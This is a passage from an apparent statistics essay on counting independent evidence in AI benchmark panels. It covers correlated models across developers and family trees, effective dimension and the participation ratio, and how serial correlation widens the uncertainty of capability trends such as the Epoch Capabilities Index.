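The simplest way to turn such correlations into an effective number is to put related models into equal groups. Suppose there are G groups of m models. Two models in the same group correlate at ρ<sub>w</sub>, and two in different groups at ρ<sub>b</sub>. Each model's deviation from the mean then has three parts. A fraction ρ<sub>b</sub> of the variance is common to all models, a fraction ρ<sub>w</sub> − ρ<sub>b</sub> is common to the group, and the remaining 1 − ρ<sub>w</sub> is the model's own. Averaging over all the models leaves the common part unchanged, divides the variance of the group part by G, and divides the variance of the individual part by the total number of models:

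$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}} = \rho_b + \frac{\rho_w - \rho_b}{G} + \frac{1 - \rho_w}{Gm}.$$

The invented panel has 20 models, with a correlation of 0.5 within each of the five developers and none between them, so the right-hand side is 0 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125. This gives the earlier answer of 8 independent models. If models from different developers also correlate at 0.2, the right-hand side rises to 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.025 = 0.285, and the effective number falls to about 3.5.

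| Correlation within developers | None between developers | 0.1 between developers | 0.2 between developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

A weak correlation between developers can reduce the effective number of models more than a strong correlation within them, because each model in the panel has three others from the same developer and 16 from different ones. The correlation between developers also limits the gain from adding models. With correlations of 0.5 within developers and 0.2 between them, unlimited models from the same five developers would raise the effective number only from 3.5 to 3.8. Unlimited developers would raise it to 5.

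The correlation within developers can be estimated by comparing the spread of the developers' averages with the spread of models around those averages, though five developers give only a rough estimate. The correlation between developers can't be estimated from the panel's scores, because a component common to all 20 models shifts every score equally, as a lenient grader would, and leaves the differences between models unchanged.

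Whether that common part counts as an error depends on the claim. If the claim is about the average of models built with today's methods and data, the effect those methods and data have on every model is part of that average. If the claim extends to models that might be built in other ways, the common part is an error, and estimating its size requires evidence from outside the panel.

### Counting species on a family tree

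Grouping models by developer treats all of a developer's models as equally related, although one may be a small update of another while a third was trained from scratch. Biologists face the same problem with species and handle it with a family tree. In the simplest model of evolution, a trait such as body size drifts at random along each branch. Two species share all the drift that happened before their lineages split, so the correlation between their traits is the time from the root of the tree to the split, divided by the time from the root to the present.

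In 2008 the statistician Cécile Ané used these correlations to define an effective number of species. Let R be the table of correlations between species. The effective number is the sum of all the entries of its inverse:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \mathbf{1}^{\mathsf{T}} R^{-1} \mathbf{1}.$$

For example, take three species, two of which shared 80% of their history while the third branched off at the root. The table and its inverse are

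$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 & 0 \\ -2.22 & 2.78 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the inverse sum to 0.56, 0.56 and 1, so the effective number is 2.11. These sums are also the relative weights that give the most precise average, so each of the two close relatives counts for a little over half as much as the third species. A plain average weights all three equally and has an effective size of only 1.96, which is less than the 2 we would get by dropping one relative and averaging the two independent species that remain. Adding a close relative at full weight to a panel of AI models can likewise make the average less precise, as the exact copy did earlier.

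For a tree of 49 mammals, Ané's measure gives an effective number of about 6.1. This is low because the mean under random drift is the common ancestor's trait value, and drift early in the tree affects many of today's species at once. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* proposes two alternatives meant to count all the independent information in the data. The first is based on the share of each species' variance that can't be predicted from the other species. In the three-species example, this share is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for each close relative and 1 for the third species. This measure gives 9.4 for the mammals. The second uses mutual information, a general measure of how much can be learned about one variable from another, and gives 14.1, but the paper describes its formula as temporary.

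The effective number also depends on how traits evolve. It rises if selection pulls a trait back towards an optimum, because the influence of distant ancestors fades. *The phylogenetic effective sample size and jumps* (Bartoszek, 2018) adds sudden changes when a lineage splits. Each new branch jumps independently, so its descendants have less in common with their relatives, which also raises the effective number.

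Even a perfect record of which AI models came from which would not be enough to determine the effective sample size. An analyst would also need to know how quickly two models' capabilities diverge after they separate. For example, a new training method on one branch might suddenly make related models much less alike.

### Building the tree from model outputs

Developers often don't disclose how their models are related. *PhyloLM* infers relationships from the models' outputs. It gives each model the same 128 fragments of text, collects 32 continuations of each, and compares the first four characters of the continuations. Two models count as close if they tend to continue the same fragments in the same way. The study covered 111 openly available models and 45 closed ones.

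In a test on five models from the Mistral family whose history is public, the method recovered the correct tree from fragments of mathematical text. With fragments of code, it recovered the right branches but misplaced the root. The researchers also used the similarities between models to predict benchmark scores for families left out of the fitting, and the predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68.

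This makes similarity of outputs a reasonable guide to which models to group together. Ané's formula needs a correlation, though, so an analyst would first have to measure how the correlation between models' scores declines as their outputs diverge.

Language models also fit a biological tree imperfectly. The ancestors of living species are extinct, but Mistral 7B is still in use, and the algorithm places it at the tip of a branch, like its descendants. Chat services add hidden text to each prompt, which changes the continuations, so most closed models had to be analysed separately.

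### The effective number of climate models

Climate scientists began estimating the effective number of independent models well before AI researchers did. Climate projections often average many models, and some modelling centres contribute several. Teams also share code, and even when they rewrite it, they often keep the same algorithms. Studies that traced this shared code found that models with code in common resemble one another far more than models without it. A common remedy is to keep one simulation per centre.

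That remedy leaves much of the dependence in place. Pennell (2009), in *On the effective number of climate models*, examined how well 24 models simulated 20th-century climate. Two different methods gave an effective number much smaller than 24, and similarities extended across all the models, including those from different centres. Pennell and Reichler (2010) continued this work in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, and later authors cite their estimate as eight.

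Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, object that this number would have implausible consequences if taken literally. If eight models had independent errors and were each equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all eight fall on the same side of the truth would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The range of their results would then be a 99% confidence interval for the true value. For the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, that range was 2.1 to 4.4 °C. Annan and Hargreaves consider this too confident because all climate models share limitations, and their average has a persistent bias that adding models does not remove.

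Their objection applies to any effective number calculated only from differences between models. It shows how much the models repeat one another, but it can't include an error they all make. That error is the common part, ρ<sub>b</sub>, in the formula for groups.

A count of independent observations can start from the statistical definition of *conditional independence*. Two models' results are independent given the true value if someone who already knows that value would not change their prediction of one result after learning the other. Whether this holds depends on what else the person knows. For an AI panel, the test is whether learning that one model failed a task should change the prediction for another model, given the task's difficulty and both models' abilities. If both come from the same base model, it probably should. An analyst who doesn't know about the shared base would have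 no reason to change the prediction, and would wrongly treat the two results as separate evidence.

Annan and Hargreaves also warn against reducing a model's weight just because it resembles others, since accurate models will resemble one another by matching reality. Strong AI models will likewise resemble one another because they solve the same tasks.

The comparison with climate models is limited because they all estimate one real climate, so a bias they share is always an error. Each model in a capability panel has its own success rate, and a weakness they all share is a real property of those models. It leads to error only when someone uses the panel to draw conclusions about other models, or uses the models' answers as estimates of something else, as in the Fermi problems.

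### Links that cross the tree

Models from different developers, or from separate branches of a family tree, can still be similar because they share training data. Grouping models by ancestry or developer doesn't account for this. In the trees from *PhyloLM*, the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families are mixed together although different organisations built them. All three trained at least partly on versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The method uses only model outputs, so it can't distinguish similarity due to descent from similarity due to shared training text.

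Some relationships between models may also be undisclosed. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the questions on HELM, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The rate was 97% for two of Meta's Llama models that are known to be related. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the Google and Writer models. Grouping models by developer would count these two as independent, although they behave almost like one model on this test.

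Merging combines the weights of existing models, so the resulting model has more than one parent. Suppose two unrelated parents have equally variable scores, and the merged model's deviations are the average of theirs. The merged model then correlates at about 0.71 with each parent, while the parents are uncorrelated with each other. No ordinary family tree can produce this pattern. If all the tips are equally far from the root, the two lowest correlations among any three models must be equal, but here they are 0 and 0.71. If a tree attached the merged model to only one parent, the three models would count as about 2.0 independent models. With both links included, and the scores scaled to equal variance, they count as about 1.5. Analysts can check whether real correlations break this equality, allowing for sampling error.

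*Distillation*, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can make models similar even when their developers share no code or weights. Tieman and Markou suggest that it may be one reason models from 20 providers give such similar responses, as may common data, architectures and training methods. They did not test these causes separately.

Suppose three of the five developers in the invented panel distilled from the same outside model, so that their 12 models resemble one another as closely as models from a single developer. The panel then has one group of 12 models and two groups of four. With a correlation of 0.5 within groups and none between them, the correlations sum to 98, so the effective number is 400/98, or about 4.1, compared with 8 when the models are grouped by developer.

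Similarity between models can be measured directly, without knowing its source. Tieman and Markou compare models by compressing their responses to 100 open-ended prompts. If two responses are built in similar ways, a compression program can store them in less space together than separately. They then remove the similarity that remains after shuffling the characters in each response, because it reflects only length and the mix of characters. With ability and similarity of meaning held constant, pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, so the measure can't replace correlations estimated from actual results.

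An analyst can estimate those correlations from earlier benchmarks that the same models attempted, as Qiu did for related tasks. The estimates would reflect undisclosed links between models if those links affect the new tasks in the same way. Without such data, an effective number based on developers' names is best treated as an upper limit, because including any positive link it misses would lower it.

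## Why the number of capability dimensions is not the number of observations

Analysts also summarise the correlations in a panel by counting the distinct directions in which models differ. If the models that do well at programming are always the ones that do well at mathematics, the two subjects form a single direction. Studies of AI benchmarks usually find few directions, sometimes only one or two across dozens of benchmarks. The number of directions is a different quantity from the number of observations, so finding one or two directions does not mean that dozens of scores are worth only one or two observations.

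### Principal components and the participation ratio

Suppose many models have scores on six benchmarks, with each benchmark's scores rescaled to have a variance of 1. A *principal component* is a weighted sum of the six scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component is the sum with the largest variance across models. The second has the largest variance among the sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to the sixth. A component's *eigenvalue*, λ, is its variance across models, and the six eigenvalues add up to 6.

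The *participation ratio* turns the eigenvalues into an effective dimension:

$$d = \frac{(\sum \lambda)^2}{\sum \lambda^2}.$$

It equals 1 if one component has all the variance, and 6 if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and all six components have equal variance. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7, the first component is proportional to the plain sum of the scores, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.5. The other five components share the remaining 1.5, or 0.3 each, so

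$$d = \frac{6^2}{4.5^2 + 5 \times 0.3^2} = \frac{36}{20.7} \approx 1.74.$$

The squared eigenvalues add up to the sum of the squared correlations in the table, so the participation ratio is n²/Σρ², while the effective sample size of an average is n²/Σρ. For the six benchmarks, the effective sample size is 36/27, or 1.33. Squaring makes a positive correlation count for less, which helps explain why Bugaud's count of dimensions for 17 models (2.5 to 3.6) was higher than their effective number for an average (1.75). Squaring also removes the sign. Two results with a correlation of −0.5 have an effective sample size of 4 for estimating an average, because their errors partly cancel, but a participation ratio of 1.6.

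### Effective dimension in real benchmarks

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) calculated the participation ratio for 22 benchmarks and sets of benchmarks. They first subtracted each task's average success rate so tasks that are hard for every model don't count as a direction. The table shows some of their results, with the value that random data would give.

| Data | Tasks or scores × models | Effective dimension | Random baseline |
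|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 × 4,576 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 98 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 47 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 106 |
| BigCodeBench (code completion) | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 135 |

The number of categories in a benchmark is a poor guide to its dimension. The Berkeley leaderboard, which tests whether models call software tools correctly, has 20 categories but a dimension of only 1.5. BigCodeBench covers a single category, practical programming, and has the highest dimensions in the study.

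The random baseline for T tasks and N models is

$$d_{\text{random}} = \frac{TN}{T+N}.$$

If every entry were random and independent, the measured correlation between two tasks would still differ from zero by chance, and its square would average about 1/N. The squared correlations for T tasks would then add up to about T + T²/N, and dividing T² by this sum gives the baseline dimension for random data. The dimension of SWE-bench Verified is only 7.5% of this baseline, so its tasks clearly share some structure.

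The raw values still overstate the number of abilities, because luck strongly affects each success or failure. Suppose one ability drives all 200 tasks in a panel, but luck lowers the correlation between any two tasks to 0.3. With many models, the participation ratio is 200²/(200 + 200 × 199 × 0.09), or about 10.6. In Sha and Zhao's tests on simulated success-or-failure data, the ratio overestimated the number of abilities by a factor of 1.5 to 8, with the largest errors when there were few abilities. It still ranked the datasets by number of abilities nearly correctly.

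Correcting the values by estimating the correlations behind the success-or-failure results roughly halves them, to about 4 for SWE-bench Verified. For BigCodeBench, only eight components were stronger than those in randomly shuffled data. When Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves, only the first component, and marginally the second, appeared consistently in both.

The effective dimension also depends on the number of models and on how finely the results are divided. Reducing the number of models in the BigCodeBench data from 153 to 10 lowered the dimension from 29 to 7. MMLU-Pro has a dimension of 6.8 with 47 models, but 20.8 in a different dataset with 118. If scores on its questions are first averaged within each of its 14 subjects, the dimension is 1.1, because averaging removes most of the random variation.

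The measured dimension also depends on which averages are subtracted from the data. Subtracting each model's average from the SWE-bench data, as well as each task's, removes most of the differences in general ability and raises the dimension from 7.9 to 30.8. Sha and Zhao therefore recommend the measure for screening and for comparing benchmarks on similar sets of models, but warn against reading it as an exact count of abilities.

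### The dominant factor and the range of models

Benchmark scores average over many tasks, and they usually have one dominant component, which researchers often call a general capability factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports 73.7% for 54 benchmarks of AI agents, but that figure comes from only eight models, which can't yield more than seven components regardless of the number of benchmarks. If the first component accounts for a share s of the variance, the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, is at most 1/s², or about 1.8 for a share of 75%.

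The research organisation Epoch AI found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the first component accounted for about half of the variance in its benchmark data. All its weights were positive, as expected of general ability. A second component had borderline statistical significance. It separated models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile, and the highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

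Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the dominant component. Models may have a single underlying ability that improves performance on everything, or they may have many separate abilities, which developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. But a model's general score should predict its performance on an unfamiliar kind of task if a single ability is responsible, and may not if developers have to work on each ability separately. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for separate abilities.

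In another analysis, Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories. (Its description of the method swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.) Some pairs had only five models in common, and with five models a rank correlation must be perfect to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

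Epoch AI also warns that the correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on the range of models covered. METR's time-horizon evaluations cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models so far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. If a benchmark covers only recent models, its ranking can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

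The range of ability among the models has a similar effect. Suppose a common ability accounts for 70% of the variance in scores on each of six benchmarks, and an analyst keeps only the stronger half of the models. If ability is normally distributed, its variance falls to 36% of the original, while the benchmark-specific variance stays the same. The correlation between benchmarks drops from 0.7 to 0.46, and the participation ratio rises from 1.74 to about 2.9, although neither the benchmarks nor the remaining models have changed.

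Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, found increases of about this size. Keeping only the top half of models raised the participation ratio from 1.88 to 2.86 for the six Open LLM Leaderboard scores, and from 2.11 to 4.80 for a set of 12 benchmarks. The ratio fell from 7.12 to 5.71 for a more varied set of 31 benchmarks from Epoch AI's data, perhaps because that set started with only 49 models.

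### The common factor through time

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the common factor comes from general progress. Of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and science. Among these 19 models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and the effective dimension was 1.23.

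Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only the deviations from it. The first component's share fell to 77%, and the dimension rose to 1.61. The time trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark, which is enough by itself to make otherwise unrelated benchmarks correlate at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the deviations were still strongly correlated across benchmarks, so general progress explains only part of the common factor.

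Krakauer also analysed two periods separately. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers pursuing more varied designs and specialities. But each period had only seven complete models. With so few, the first component's share of the variance reaches 58% at the 95th percentile even when the scores are randomly shuffled. The second component was not significant in either period.

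The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. Some models may have scored near the maximum on the easier benchmarks, which would weaken the correlations even if developers had not specialised. The decline is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that needs more data.

A larger study also leaves the effect of time uncertain. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. Adjusting for release date reduced the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ranged from a 33 percentage point decrease to a 5 point increase.

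Model size can have the same effect as time. Kearns (2025) concludes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard is largely a proxy for parameter count. According to Zhu, adjusting for size in that study lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

### One ability, many observations

A single dimension can still support many useful observations. Suppose one ability accounts for 70% of the variance in every benchmark's scores, and the other 30% is independent across benchmarks. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.7, as in the six-benchmark example. An analyst who averages a model's scores on n benchmarks estimates its ability with an error variance of 0.3/n.

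| Benchmarks | Effective dimension | Standard error of estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 1.74 | 0.22 |
| 24 | 1.96 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.02 | 0.05 |

The standard errors are in units of one benchmark's standard deviation. Going from six benchmarks to 24 barely changes the effective dimension, but it halves the standard error. The dimension would be 1 if the scores reflected only the ability. It levels off near 2 here because the participation ratio also counts some of the independent variation.

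As with the chess puzzle and the tax question, the correlation of 0.7 reflects differences between models and doesn't make the estimate for one model less precise. Only the remaining 30% of the variance is error, and that error is independent from one benchmark to the next, so 24 benchmarks provide 24 independent measurements of the ability. Correlated errors would reduce that number, but the correlation between benchmarks across models doesn't show whether the errors are correlated.

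Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply a one-dimensional model of this kind to real data. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, there are 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. Two of these 255 numbers are fixed to set the scale, and the researchers estimated the other 253 from 1,324 scores. One dimension here means one capability number per model, and the precision of each number depends on how many scores the model has and how informative they are.

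The model has systematic errors. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Such errors are evidence of a second dimension, and more scores on the same benchmarks would not remove them.

A panel can also have many dimensions and few useful observations. Suppose ten tasks test ten unrelated skills, and each model attempts each task once. With enough models, the effective dimension is 10. But each model's success rate in each skill is estimated from a single attempt, so if the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 50 percentage points. A panel of 100 equally difficult tasks that all test one skill has only one underlying dimension, but it measures a success rate of 50% with a standard error of 5 points.

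The ten tasks would also have a dimension of 10 if the models' results were coin tosses, so a high dimension may reflect varied skills or only luck. Repeated attempts can distinguish the two, because differences in skill persist across attempts.

The effective dimension of a table can be far smaller than its number of independent observations. In the random baseline, a table of 500 tasks and 134 models filled with independent random results has 67,000 independent observations but an effective dimension of about 106.

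Another reason the effective dimension can't replace an effective sample size is that it is one number for the whole panel, while tasks and models each have their own effective sample size. Once the analyst has decided which averages to subtract, the participation ratio is the same whether it is calculated from correlations between tasks or between models. The invented panel has only 20 models, so it has at most 19 dimensions after each task's average is subtracted. Its tasks were worth 80 independent ones for measuring a single model's score when results correlated at 0.5 within families, and its models were worth 8 when they correlated at 0.5 within developers.

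### Redundancy, breadth and missing scores

The effective dimension helps find benchmarks that rank models in nearly the same order. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, MMLU-Pro has a rank correlation of 0.96 with BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. Sha and Zhao found that removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30.

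They also divide the leaderboard's dimension of 1.7 by its six scores and conclude that only 28% of the scores carry independent information. This is reasonable as a count of directions, but the other 72% may still add precision. Removing a redundant benchmark can also change the ranking. Without MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place and 1,477 of the 4,576 models moved by more than 100 places.

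Much of that movement probably comes from the weights, since a plain average counts an ability twice if two benchmarks measure it. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) warns of the same distortion, but notes that a highly redundant benchmark may still be useful for representing the ability it shares with others. An analyst can keep both benchmarks to improve precision and give each less weight.

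The number of dimensions also affects how much of a model's ability a set of benchmarks covers. Wang split 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92% of the trials, a different model ranked first on each set, though near-ties probably explain some of these cases. Adding questions to the benchmarks in one set would make that set's ranking more precise, but would not show how the models perform on the other six benchmarks.

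A second factor can carry information even when it is too weak for a standard test to detect. The test Zhu used retained only one factor, but three factors predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than a single average did. For the four benchmarks of economically useful work, the three factors explained 81% of the variance, compared with 77% for the average. The three factors did better with linear methods, which predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

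Having few dimensions also makes it possible to predict missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which is 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When they hid some of these scores and predicted them from the rest, two dimensions gave the best predictions. This may be partly because so many scores were missing, since weaker dimensions take more data to estimate. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, they predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

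This can save a developer from running an expensive test when a rough answer is enough. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that a benchmark with predictable scores is still useful, since running it can show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test questions before. Predicted scores are also not new observations. Filling the 8,568 empty cells would complete the table of 11,172 scores, but all its information would still come from the original 2,604 and the assumptions behind the predictions. Treating every cell as an independent measurement would give intervals about half as wide as the same calculation gives for the real scores alone.

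## Successive model generations and the trend over time

A model has one release date, however many tasks it attempts. All 200 of a model's cells in the invented panel therefore share the same date, and a trend fitted to release dates has at most 20 observations, one per model. Adding tasks makes the estimate for each model more precise but does not add observations to the trend.

Suppose the 20 models were released at even intervals over three years, and their average scores scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Under the earlier variance components, the limited number of tasks and attempts would alone produce a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, and real differences between models would alone produce 4.7. The estimated yearly trend then has a standard error of 1.23 points, which unlimited tasks would lower only to 1.15. An analyst who allowed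 for task difficulty but otherwise treated the 4,000 cells as independent would report a standard error of 0.44 points.

Even 20 may be too many, because each generation builds on the one before.

### Inherited progress and inherited deviations

Inheriting a predecessor's abilities does not by itself reduce the effective number of observations, because inherited progress is part of the trend. If every release kept all the abilities of the last one and scored exactly two points higher, neighbouring scores would be close, but two releases would determine the trend exactly.

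The effective sample size falls when models inherit their predecessors' *deviations* from the trend. Suppose a developer finds unusually good training data and releases a model 5 points above the trend line. If its next three models use the same data, they will probably be above the line too, and all four high scores will reflect that one discovery.

How much this matters depends on how long deviations from the trend last. If one model scores 5 points above the trend line, the next might be expected to score 0, 3 or 5 points above it. The same data would have very different standard errors in these three cases.

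### Independent scatter

If the expected deviation is 0, each model scatters around the line independently. Let t<sub>i</sub> be a model's release date, t̄ the average date and σ² the variance of the deviations. The slope of the fitted line then has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}.$$

The sum measures how spread out the dates are. In the invented panel it is 16.6, so the standard error is 5/√16.6, or 1.23 points a year. Doubling the number of releases within the same three years would cut the standard error by about 30%, while spreading the same 20 releases over six years would halve it.

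### Deviations that fade

If the expected deviation is 3 points, each model inherits a fraction φ = 0.6 of the previous model's deviation and adds some new luck of its own. Two models k releases apart then have deviations that correlate at φ<sup>k</sup>, a pattern called *serial correlation*. In a long series, the design effect for an average is the same as for a simulated chain:

$$1 + 2(\varphi + \varphi^2 + \varphi^3 + \dots) = 1 + \frac{2\varphi}{1-\varphi} = \frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}.$$

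Dividing the number of models by this factor gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n(1-\varphi)}{1+\varphi}.$$

With φ = 0.6, the factor is 4 and 20 models are worth 5. (The exact figure for a series of 20 is 5.5, because models near either end have fewer neighbours.)

This count applies to the average deviation, and the count for the slope is slightly higher. A fitted slope subtracts early scores from late ones, so a deviation that lasts long enough to affect both partly cancels. For 20 evenly spaced releases, correlation multiplies the variance of the slope by 2.9, compared with 3.6 for the average, so the 20 models are equivalent to about 7 independent ones. The standard error of the trend is then 2.1 points a year.

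Releasing models more often adds little independent information if deviations fade with time. With 40 releases in the same three years, consecutive releases would be half as far apart and their deviations would correlate at about 0.78. The formula gives an effective sample size of 40 × 0.22/1.78, which is again about 5.

### Progress that accumulates

If the expected deviation is still 5 points, luck never fades. Each model starts where the last one stopped, gains an average amount for the time that has passed, and adds a random step:

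$$y_i = y_{i-1} + \mu\,(t_i - t_{i-1}) + u_i.$$

This is a *random walk with drift*. The drift μ is the underlying yearly rate of progress, and the steps u<sub>i</sub> are independent, with variance ω² per year. A training method that every later model keeps would produce a permanent step.

Adding up all the gains over T years cancels every score except the first and the last. The best estimate of the drift, and its variance, are

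$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_{\text{last}} - y_{\text{first}}}{T}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\omega^2}{T}.$$

The number of releases does not appear in the formula for the standard error of the trend. The economist Robert Merton made this point about share prices in 1980. Observing prices more often improves the estimate of how much they fluctuate, but only a longer record improves the estimate of their average return.

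To compare this case with fading deviations, suppose each release in the invented panel again adds new luck with a standard deviation of 4 points. Over 19 steps, the accumulated luck has a standard deviation of 4 × √19 = 17.4 points. Dividing by the panel's three years gives the drift a standard error of 5.8 points a year.

Ordinary regression does not reveal any of this uncertainty because the fitted line tilts to follow the random walk, which makes the deviations from it look small. The table compares the slope's true standard error with the one regression would typically report, both in points per year.

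| Assumption | True, 20 releases | Reported, 20 releases | True, 40 releases | Reported, 40 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scatter | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Deviations that fade | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Random walk with drift | 6.2 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 0.8 |

For 20 releases, the regression output looks similar in all three cases, although the true error for the random walk is five times that for independent scatter. The random walk's true error is 6.2 rather than 5.8 because regression is a slightly inefficient way to estimate drift. Doubling the releases makes the output look more precise without improving the estimate. For a long random walk, regression understates the standard error by a factor of about √(1.5n).

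In 1984, Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang fitted straight lines to simulated random walks with no drift. With 100 observations, they found a trend that was significant at the 5% level about 87% of the time. Steven Durlauf and Peter Phillips proved in 1988 that the test statistic grows without limit as observations are added, so a long enough random walk will almost always appear to have a trend.

### Why short series rarely settle the question

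An analyst can try to tell the three cases apart by checking whether neighbouring models deviate from the fitted line in the same direction. With 20 releases, the correlation between neighbouring deviations would average about −0.1 for independent scatter (slightly negative because deviations from a fitted line must sum to zero), 0.4 for deviations that fade with φ = 0.6, and 0.5 for a random walk. In any one series, the measured correlation can easily differ from its average by 0.2. Twenty releases may therefore be enough to cast doubt on independence, but they are too few to tell fading deviations from a random walk, even though the standard error is nearly three times as large for a random walk.

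Extra releases within the same years would help only a little, because an analyst has to track a deviation from the trend over a longer period to see whether it fades.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known trend of this kind uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI uses the S-shaped statistical model of Ho and colleagues and estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several benchmarks. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs results on at least four. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

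All the scores come from one calculation, so new results can change the scores of older models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable 5.1 was at 166 by late October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Astra had reached 169 by 11 November. An error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty can also affect many models at once.

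Epoch AI estimates the trend by fitting straight lines to the models that set a record on release. It fits one line to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to earlier, non-reasoning models. The reasoning line covers 13 models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises 14 points a year. The other line covers 10 models and rises 6 points a year.

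Epoch AI gets an interval for each rate by recalculating the index in 500 bootstrap samples, refitting the line in each, and taking the middle 90% of the slopes. This interval reflects uncertainty in the models' scores but treats the set of models as fixed. If every score were exact, all 500 slopes would be identical and the interval would have zero width, even though 13 releases would still be a small sample of those that could have happened. The shaded band around Epoch AI's line is wider because it is a prediction interval for the next record-setting model, so it also includes the scatter of models around the line.

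The standard error of the underlying rate estimated from the 13 published scores depends heavily on how deviations from the trend are correlated over time. It is 0.6 points a year if the deviations are independent, and 1.4 if they fade gradually, with a correlation of 0.6 over the average gap of 53 days. If they accumulate as a random walk, it is 3.5, which gives a 95% interval from about 7 to 23 points a year. In the random walk case, with steps this uneven, reducing the standard error to one point a year would take about 21 years of data.

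The scores don't clearly favour one assumption. Neighbouring deviations from the line correlate at 0.03. With only 13 releases, the expected correlation is about −0.15 for independent scatter and 0.3 for a random walk, and chance could easily explain the difference from either. The scores typically deviate from the line by 1.1 points, compared with an expected 1.6 for a random walk with such uneven steps, which is mild evidence against a pure random walk. Part of the unevenness is probably measurement error, which does not accumulate, so 3.5 is best treated as a high estimate.

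### Plotting only the record-setters

It is sensible to ask how fast the best available model improves, and we can estimate this by fitting a trend only to models that set a record. This selection also changes the statistics, because a model can set a record partly through luck.

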